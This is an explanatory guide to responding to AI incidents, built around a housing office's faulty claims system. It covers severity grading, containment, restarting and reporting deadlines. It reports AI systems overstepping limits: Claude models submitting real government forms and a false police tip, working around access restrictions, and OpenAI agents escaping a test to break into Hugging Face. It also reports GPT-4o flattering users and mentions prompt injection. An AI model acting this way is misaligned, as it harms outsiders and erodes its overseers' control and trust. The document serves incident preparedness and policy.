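Confirmation matters most for alarms from the daily sample. Staff estimate a 2.5–10% chance each year that a faulty update slips past their tests, while the original sampling rule produces about 0.9 false alarms a year. If faulty updates were the only real problem, roughly 90% or more of alarms would be false, even though a false alarm happens on only 0.3% of days. The officer can often tell a real alarm from a false one by reading the five errors. Ordinary mistakes tend to have little in common, so four misread payslips from people with two jobs would point to a fault.

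### A four-level severity scale

Since NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scoring to future work, the office has to write its own scale. It could start with this one:

| Level | People affected by one fault | Worst effect on a household | Control of the system | Whom to ring | Contain within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 Minor** | 0–4 | Payment up to two days late | Normal | Nobody; record it in the incident log | Next working day |
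| **2 Moderate** | 5–20 | Payment more than two days late | One safeguard failed and another worked | Claims manager | 4 hours |
| **3 Serious** | 21–500 | A landlord threatens eviction | The system acts outside its task, but staff can stop it | Also the digital services manager, the supplier and the director of housing | 30 minutes |
| **4 Critical** | Over 500 | Someone is about to lose their home | Staff cannot stop the system | Also the city's chief executive and lawyers | At once, before triage ends |

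An incident gets the highest level it reaches in any of the three middle columns. The charity's call is level 3 because of the number of people. The officer has 15 minutes left after triage to hold refusals. For a single household facing eviction, containment might mean an emergency payment and a call to the landlord. Individual playbooks can add names to the call list.

Response time is measured from when anyone at the office receives the warning, rather than from when triage begins, so that it includes any time the message sat unread over a weekend. On the telephone, staff should give the severity level's name as well as its number, since some organisations use 1 for their worst incidents.

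Near misses need two grades, one for what happened and one for what could plausibly have happened. If a test catches the payslip fault an hour before launch, the event is level 1 because nobody lost money, but it could have been level 3. The first grade sets the response time, and managers use the second to decide how much effort to put into understanding the event afterwards.

### Testing escalation criteria on real incidents

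Written criteria can look complete and still miss the incidents they are meant to catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten documented incidents. They rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, but less well for harm that builds up gradually. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the team was testing its own framework, but the weaknesses it found would also be a problem for a housing office.

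Assessing every event separately can understate how serious an incident is. When people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual deepfakes, it produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. The European Union's rules for digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, address this problem by requiring firms to add together computer incidents that share a root cause. The housing office's scale similarly counts everyone affected by one fault, so staff don't record 180 separate level 1 events.

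An incident can also cause several kinds of moderate harm at once. When scored against numerical descriptions of severity, the deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. The framework had no method for combining those scores. The housing office could address this simply by raising an incident one level if it reaches the same level in all three middle columns.

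Waiting for confirmed harm is dangerous when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to events such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The office applies it in the "control of the system" column, where an agent that starts booking repair visits without instruction is level 3 even if every visit turns out to be useful.

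Thresholds also have to be measurable. Staff can't count "serious harm to health". California's reporting law does give figures, but they are so high (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) that many grave incidents don't meet them. DORA's more practical figures include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, and losses above €100,000. Staff also need the right data to apply a threshold. If the claims log doesn't record how many jobs a claimant has, the duty officer can't find the 240 refusals.

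These criteria are hardest to apply to harm that never stops. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Staff would learn to ignore the constant alerts if this always counted as an incident, but nobody would respond if it never did. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerated level of harm and escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

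The housing office's sampling rule already works this way. It treats 20 errors a day as normal and triggers an alarm only when the number rises, so staff may stop seeing those 20 errors as harm.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that its models had taken during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

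One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, supposedly from someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. The test instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

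Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8 and says the company shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review. Anthropic and the police met on October 8, which may explain the difference. With either date, the time Anthropic took to find the tip makes up almost 90% of the delay.

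The police could not have shortened the delay much, because the tip had gone into spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic made contact, and then found it in its records. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. An organisation whose AI agents can reach outsiders can't count on those outsiders to notice an incident.

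The department called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. It told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". It added that the department's own filters had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

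Anthropic gives a milder account. It describes the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and as significantly less severe, in alignment and security terms, than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It considers the police tip different because the model seemed to be producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic added that its assessment might change.

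In judging how serious the incident was, Anthropic looked mainly at what the behaviour revealed about its models, while the police considered what a false lead could do to a family or an investigation. On the housing office's scale, the tip caused almost no actual harm but had a much higher grade for potential harm. An operator that records only actual harm is likely to underestimate how serious the event will seem to the people affected.

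According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible after finding the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and began changing how it trains its models. Bot Mutiny reports that new blocking tools stopped every disclosed case when Anthropic tried them. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop an unfamiliar case, because Anthropic already knew what the disclosed ones looked like.

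The visa forms are a clearer example of a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. In May and August, the department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

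EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one visa application to May and the other 19 to August, and says that transcript reviews later revealed the pattern. The article doesn't name its sources, but if the dates are right, Anthropic had about three months in which a review of the first case could have prevented the rest. On its own, the May application would have ranked at the bottom of a severity scale based on actual harm, because it was one incomplete form that nobody processed.

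## Stopping the harm and restoring service

When the duty officer grades the charity's call as level 3, nobody knows why the claims system is rejecting claims from people with two jobs. The officer has 15 minutes left to contain the harm. Switching the system off would contain it, but would also delay about 1,700 approvals a day for households that also need their rent money.

### From a filter to a full shutdown

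The office can choose among six main measures, listed roughly from mildest to strongest. The times and costs are estimates for its own systems.

| Measure | At the housing office | Time to take effect | Cost to users | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter** | Hold refusals of people with two jobs | Minutes if the switch exists, hours if someone has to write it | A short wait for about 80 people a day | The fault also affects people outside the filter |
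| **Rate limit** | Let the system decide at most 1,000 claims a day | Minutes | Half of all claimants wait longer | Errors continue at about 30 a day |
| **Human approval** | A caseworker checks every refusal | Minutes | A short wait for 360 people a day | Caseworkers run out of time, or approve without reading |
| **Removing a tool or feature** | The repairs agent loses its access to the booking system | Minutes | Tenants book by telephone | The fault lies in the main task, or the agent has another way to act |
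| **Rollback** | The supplier restores the previous version | Hours to a day or more | Recent improvements disappear | The old version is unavailable or has the same fault |
| **Full shutdown** | Caseworkers decide every claim | Minutes to stop, days to find staff | Everyone waits, unless 22 caseworkers are free | The backlog does more harm than the fault |

Staff need to know more about the fault to use a narrower measure. A filter for people with two jobs would reduce caseworkers' checking from 30 hours a day to under seven. But the duty officer has opened only three cases, and the update may also be misreading payslips from one large employer. It is safer to hold every refusal on the first day and narrow the hold once caseworkers have seen whom the fault affects.

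A rate limit does little for the claims system but is more useful against harm that depends on volume, such as an agent that starts emailing every tenant. Filters are weak against attackers. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that fixing the cause of an incident like this doesn't necessarily prevent future ones. Blocking the one letter that fooled the claims system gains the office some time, but caseworkers still need to approve large payments.

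The choice also depends on how the system is built. For a model that remembers earlier conversations, CoSAI recommends resetting the memory, because a bad instruction could survive there. For a system that looks up documents before it answers, staff should quarantine any suspect ones. For an agent, they should disable its tools and tighten its permissions.

Security teams often contain an attack by cutting a computer off from the network. This works less well with agents, which act through accounts and keys that other systems accept. In an abstract for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment must limit what an agent is authorised to do. The housing office therefore needs a list of every account its repairs agent can use. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on the work of the Amazon Web Services team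 that helps customers with security incidents. He finds that such accounts and keys are often missing from responders' inventories, so nobody knows how to revoke them or which service will stop as a result.

### Saving the evidence

Under the playbook, staff copy the logs before anyone changes the model, and NIST, NSA and CISA also list evidence collection ahead of shutdown. CoSAI also wants copies of the model's weights and any database the model searches. The housing office can't copy the weights of a model it only rents, so the duty officer should ask the supplier to keep the faulty version.

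CoSAI and Brennen also call for a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence. The office will need one if the supplier disputes the logs or a claimant goes to court.

Staff can make the copies while refusals are on hold, but if an agent is placing false repair orders, there may be no similarly mild way to limit the harm while they copy. They should then revoke its access first and accept that they may lose some evidence.

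### A plan for the weeks without an explanation

Brennen's short-term containment plan has to be written before deployment, because otherwise staff have to find people, switches and money during an incident. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's column for the IAPP, Hengesbaugh (2026) observes that many organisations have well-tested crisis plans but not many have updated them for AI.

The housing office's plan could fit on a page:

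- **First hour.** The duty officer holds every refusal and asks the supplier to keep the faulty version.
- **First week.** Four caseworkers check the held refusals. The claims manager narrows the hold if all the errors fall in one group, and the supplier restores the previous version if that passes the office's tests.
- **Each Monday after that.** The claims manager renews the hold in writing or proposes a different measure.
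- **After three weeks.** The director of housing decides whether to stay with the old version, change supplier or give the work back to caseworkers.

Checking held refusals for three weeks takes about 450 hours of staff time, and a full shutdown of the same length takes about 2,500. The office should know before launch where those hours would come from. It should also expect tired caseworkers to start agreeing with the system. To check for this, the claims manager can slip a few known errors into the queue each week and count how many the caseworkers catch.

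Brennen says an incident policy should address nine topics, including "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a problem to learn more and stopping it. Watching an intruder can make sense because they may reveal which other systems are compromised. There is little reason to watch the payslip fault, since the logs will still be there next week and 60 households lose their support each day it continues.

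### Deciding within the hour

The number of people a fault harms depends on how long each step takes:

wrong refusals = 60 a day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to take effect)

Under the office's original sampling rule, detection takes 2.7 days on average. If the hold takes effect as soon as someone orders it, and a committee needs three days to decide, the system wrongly refuses about 340 people (60 a day for 5.7 days). If the duty officer decides within an hour, the total is about 165. In both cases, about 160 of the refusals happen before detection, so almost all the harm that can still be prevented depends on how quickly someone orders the hold.

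Letting the duty officer act alone would spare about 175 people and require only a paragraph in the plan, while doubling the daily sample would spare about 80 and require a second full-time checker. The two measures also reinforce each other. If better checks catch the fault after one day, waiting three days for the committee would still raise the number of wrong refusals from 60 to 240.

Refusals can be put on hold while a committee meets. The committee might make fewer mistakes than a duty officer, because it would hear from the claims manager and a lawyer and might recognise a false alarm that the officer would not. Holding is still worthwhile even if four alarms in five are false, provided the office is willing to spend about two hours checking to prevent one wrong refusal. If it is willing to spend ten hours, holding is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 24 is real. Once an officer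 has confirmed two plain mistakes, the chance of a real fault is well above both thresholds.

An hour is too slow for some incidents. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to fast cyberattacks, cites one security firm's finding that in 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. The guide advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy, enforced by software, that sets the response to defined scenarios. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft also calls for defining the conditions for "disabling AI autonomy".

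For example, the claims software could automatically start holding refusals when the day's total for people with two jobs reaches 50, compared with the usual 20. With the faulty update, the hold would begin on the first day, after about 38 wrong refusals. The office would still need the daily sample and a duty officer to catch faults affecting groups whose refusals nobody counts.

### When stopping does more harm

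According to Saul, Amazon Web Services customers often improvise containment during an incident and do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task leaves other systems with wrong or incomplete data. If the housing office cuts off its repairs agent after it books a plumber but before it records the visit, the plumber arrives at a flat where nobody is expecting one. Rolling back a model also breaks services that depended on the new version.

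A full shutdown of the claims system would harm people through delay. Suppose the office can free eight caseworkers, who decide 720 claims a day between them. The other 1,280 claims pile up, and about 1,090 of those would normally be approved. Suppose also that a wrongly refused household waits 20 days for its money, so that each day of the fault costs 60 × 20, or 1,200 household-days without support. The comparison then looks like this, if the system clears the backlog as soon as it restarts:

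| Working days | Household-days of delay under a full shutdown | Household-days without support if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 3,260 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 16,300 | 6,000 |

The harm from the fault rises steadily, but the harm from the shutdown accelerates because each day's backlog joins a longer queue. On these figures, a one-day shutdown is about as bad as the fault and a five-day one is almost three times worse. The table probably understates the harm from the fault, since it leaves out people who never challenge a wrong refusal and families whose landlords act on one. Holding refusals is much better than either, because four caseworkers can do it and approvals continue as normal.

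This is why Saul recommends drawing up a decision tree for each part of an AI system before any incident. It lists the containment options, what the organisation would lose under each, and who has the authority to accept that loss. In his slides, he also asks for the losses from doing nothing, which are easily forgotten when a meeting is only about a shutdown. For the claims system, the tree should also list the order in which caseworkers take claims if everything stops, with households that have an eviction date first.

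### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

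OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

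Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, yet had no launch test for it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so the testers' unease was not formal grounds for blocking this one. OpenAI launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

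OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days.

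OpenAI acted within hours of recognising the problem, using a fast, partial measure while it prepared a slower, more complete one. The housing office could do the same by holding refusals while its supplier restores the old version. OpenAI's larger delays came earlier, from the two days of monitoring and the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI published two accounts of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The first was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to April 29. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised changes to training and system prompts, more user testing before deployment, and more user control over the model's personality. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer account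 of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

That second account lists changes to the process:

- Problems of behaviour, including personality, reliability and deception, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and the launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
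- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These promises come from the company that made the mistake, and neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update hurt. The last promise matters most to a deployer. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it in advance and included too little information in the release notes. A housing office that tested only the updates its supplier described as major would not have tested this one.

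### What organisations report doing

Most organisations publish far less than OpenAI did, so researchers have to rely on news reports. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with each entry represented by one news article. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every response the articles described, and it found responses in 6,902 entries. The model then gave each of these entries up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response. The team took 23 types from an MIT list of recommended safeguards and added nine after seeing what the articles contained. A formatting fault removed nine entries, leaving 6,893.

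| Reported response | Share of labelled entries, across the three databases |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

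Investigation was the most common label in all three databases. The least common was protection against conflicts of interest, which the model seems to have applied to only six entries. Containment appears in at most about a quarter of entries, which might mean that organisations investigate when they should be stopping the harm.

The data can't support that conclusion, because companies rarely publicise engineering fixes, while lawsuits make news. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only the first article linked to each incident, which is likely to mention a new investigation but miss a shutdown a week later. They think denial is undercounted, because silence and delay seldom produce an article. Some reported actions may never have happened or may not have lasted. The technology site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles, but by the following month it was reportedly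 preparing to use the tool again.

The coding held up reasonably well when two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. Agreement, measured as the number of labels two coders shared divided by the number that either had used, was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. But the two people worked from the extracted responses, not the articles, so their agreement is no evidence that the extraction was complete. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, another language model judged 87% faithful to the source. The study is a useful record of what the public gets to see, but it didn't try to measure whether responses reduced harm, so it is a poor guide to which containment measures work.

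### Checks before service resumes

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria set in advance, leadership approval at key stages and closer monitoring than usual. The director of housing could ask for five things before approving a restart:

1. Staff can explain the fault, or the supplier has restored a version that predates it.
2. The version going live has passed the playbook's tests on the wrongly refused claims and the usual past ones.
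3. Someone has tried the switch that holds refusals since the repair, and it works.
4. Enough caseworkers are free to take claims back if the fault returns.
5. A written note states what nobody yet knows, and which result will stop the system again.

Waiting for a complete explanation before restoring service would sometimes mean waiting forever. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what it had done. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that it resumed the service that spring after remedying several of the violations, while the authority's investigation continued. Although an outside body set the terms for OpenAI, the housing office has to set its own, preferably before a backlog makes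 every condition look like an obstacle.

The second check needs enough claims to be convincing. Suppose that after a repair, the system still misreads one in 50 payslips from people with two jobs. A test on 50 such claims has a 36% chance of finding no errors, and a test on 150 has a 5% chance. Staff should also include payslips in the latest layouts.

The supplier can start by sending the repaired version one claim in ten, chosen at random, while the old version handles the rest. Caseworkers check every claim the repaired version refuses. If the repair has worked, they would see about 30 refusals a day, one of them wrong. If the fault is still there, they would see about 36, seven of them wrong, and checking them would take only three hours. The office could agree to stop again at four wrong refusals in a day. That limit would catch a remaining fault on more than nine days in ten and stop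 a sound system by mistake on about one day in 60.

The repairs agent should get its permissions back one at a time, starting with reading tenants' requests and ending with booking visits. For the claims system, the hold on refusals is the last restriction to be lifted, once the repaired version has run at full volume for five working days with no more than the usual ten or so wrong refusals a day.

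## Telling affected people and authorities

Long before the last restriction is lifted, the housing office needs to contact the households that were refused rent support because of the faulty update. When the charity rings on Thursday, about 180 of them have wrongly lost that support, and most probably assume the refusal was correct. Some will borrow to cover the rent, and others will miss the deadline to appeal.

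### Who hears first

A plan can rank notices by how much harm each one could still prevent. For most incidents that gives this order:

1. **Affected people**, who can put off a loan, show a landlord the letter or ask for an emergency payment.
2. **Suppliers and customers**, who may be able to stop the same fault elsewhere.
3. **Regulators**, who can check the response and compare it with other cases.
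4. **The public**, including anyone the office has harmed but can't identify.

Staff use the ranking to decide whom to notify first when they are short of time. A notice can go out before those ranked above it, and a legal deadline can move a regulator to the top. The supplier often hears before the claimants because the duty officer calls it for help during triage. NIST, NSA and CISA list their reporting practices in a similar order, with affected parties first, then government, then the public.

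Slides from the Frontier Model Forum include affected parties in the incident response, both giving and receiving information, whereas a report to an authority usually goes one way. An office that has one press officer handle both kinds of communication may end up writing to claimants on the regulator's timetable.

The duty officer's search found 240 people with two jobs who had been refused, about 60 of them correctly. If the office promises payment to all 240, it will disappoint the 60 it correctly refused. Rechecking every case takes 20 hours, or less than a day for three caseworkers. The office can text all 240 people on Thursday morning to say that it is rechecking their refusals and has extended the appeal deadline. It should phone anyone with an eviction date first, and send the letters with payment dates once the recheck is complete.

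Mayer Brown warns that technical complexity and limits on explainability make AI incidents hard to explain, but claimants only need a plain statement such as "We misread your payslip", a payment date and a telephone number. The City of San José advises agencies to share relevant facts quickly as they emerge, follow up regularly and correct mistakes. If the office first announces 180 wrong refusals and later finds 210, it should write to the same people again.

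The figures also have to be the same for everyone who receives them. In its crisis-response slides, Google describes a central hub that keeps one live document as the source of truth and runs the main communication channels. The housing office can keep its figures on a shared page, so that the regulator and the local newspaper don't receive different totals.

The office normally tells claimants before it makes a public statement, so that nobody learns about their own case from the news. It makes an exception when it can't identify whom the fault affected. Waiting until a journalist calls is a poor choice. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

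The law firm Kilpatrick's *Faulty Intelligence* recommends basing notices to executives, insurers, regulators and customers on the incident's severity level. On the office's scale, level 2 could require letters to everyone affected. Level 3 would add a check of every legal duty and a call to the insurer, and level 4 would add a public statement the same day.

### Several clocks at once

One incident can create several reporting duties, which usually start at different times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

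Suppose the housing office were in an EU country and the European Union's AI Act already applied to its claims system in full. Suppose also that the faulty update caused a "serious incident" under the Act, which is arguable for wrongful refusals and would depend on whether they infringed fundamental rights. The clocks might run like this:

- **Monday.** The update goes live and the first wrong refusals go out. No clock starts, because nobody knows.
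- **Thursday, 9 a.m.** The charity rings. The Act's outer limit of 15 days starts, and ends on a Friday two weeks later.
- **Friday, 2 p.m.** A caseworker finds that some refusal letters contain another claimant's bank details. European data protection law allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach that could put people at risk, so the report is due on Monday at 2 p.m.
- **The next Tuesday.** The supplier confirms that its update caused the refusals. It must now report immediately, and can't use the rest of the 15 days.

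The data breach was discovered a day after the refusals, but its reporting deadline is 11 days earlier than theirs, and most of the 72 hours allowed fall on a weekend. A plan that only requires notifying regulators within 15 days would miss that deadline.

Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when the provider (here, the supplier) "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. If the office took ten days to pass on the charity's complaint, the supplier might have only five left. The law firm Freshfields mentions only the provider's awareness in its summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, so the safe course is to count from the date either of them first became aware. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell the provider of a serious incident immediately, then the importer or distributor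 and the authorities.

For each notification duty, the plan should name the event that triggers the deadline, the recipient and the person who sends the report, so that staff only have to fill in the time. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching every AI system to its notification rules in the first 30 days of building a response capability.

Staff don't need to understand an incident before reporting it. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report with more to follow, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The first report can state what happened, how many people it affected, what the office has done and what is still unknown.

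Latham & Watkins also describe a rule in the draft guidance that a provider acting quickly could break by accident. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis. The supplier should therefore tell the authority before a rollback. That message can be two lines long, and it shouldn't delay the hold on refusals.

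### Duties as of December 2026

The newest laws on AI incidents mostly bind the companies that build models. In Europe, an amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, it delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and by 12 months for the products listed in Annex I. The amendment did not roll back any duty already in force.

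The European Commission's *Article 73*, updated to the date of the amendment, puts the reporting duty in a separate chapter on post-market monitoring. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the delayed rules apply. A supplier should check this with its lawyers.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Immediately once a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 (Annex III) and August 2, 2028 (Annex I)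 |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice for general-purpose models** | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models; the code's deadlines apply to companies that signed it | Serious incidents; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: first report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force |
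| **California, SB 53** | Developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit this | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
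| **New York, RAISE Act** | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |
| **US federal process** | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | "Immediately" | Officials began designing it in October 2026 |

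The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives the two shorter limits in the first row, and Fischer and Presta give the deadlines for the three states. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act.

Federal reporting requirements are the least settled. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents to federal officials. A day later, the three agencies published their voluntary practices. As of November 30, Fischer and Presta had found no federal law that clearly required a company to report an AI breakout.

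None of the American rules in the table would bind a city housing office. Its duties come mainly from data protection law, general public law and its contracts. It can't assume that its supplier will report a payslip fault to anyone, because such a fault is far from meeting California's definition of a critical safety incident. The office therefore depends on the supplier's contractual duty to warn it.

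### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't clear that any reporting law applied, even though an intrusion into an outside company looks like the kind of event these laws exist for.

California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's triggers require physical injury or catastrophic harm, which a break-in at a software company usually doesn't cause. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had first proposed a broader bill and considers the governor's veto of it a mistake.

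The New York and Illinois laws would probably not have helped either. They require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but they use nearly the same definition of what must be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the three states' standard.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all is still disputed. It did not obviously cause any of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

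OpenAI also published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. Its voluntary steps produced much of what the public knows about the breach. But a company that reports voluntarily can leave things out, and the AI Office's complaint suggests that OpenAI's first account had gaps. In August, the company asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

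An internal plan should therefore separate the question of whether the organization must report an incident from the question of whom it has harmed. Deciding whether to report needs a lawyer and may take days. It is usually obvious who was harmed, so staff can start calling those people while the lawyer works.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, used the Hugging Face case to argue for wider reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

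1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution, so that investigators can tell whose agent did what.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal risk of reporting.
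7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation seems the most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation. By itself, it would not have brought the case under SB 53, because the law would still require an injury. Lawmakers would also have to lower the harm threshold, which the first recommendation partly does.

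The third and seventh address what happens after a report arrives. GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. So a regulator could receive a prompt report about one laboratory's faulty test environment while other laboratories kept using the same design.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these proposals are too narrow because they cover only frontier developers. When a model's weights are public, anyone can run it, and the developer may never see what goes wrong. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, with criteria based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used to train it. The housing office's repairs agent could be covered by those criteria, though probably as a low priority.

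### Legal exposure, over-reporting and secrecy

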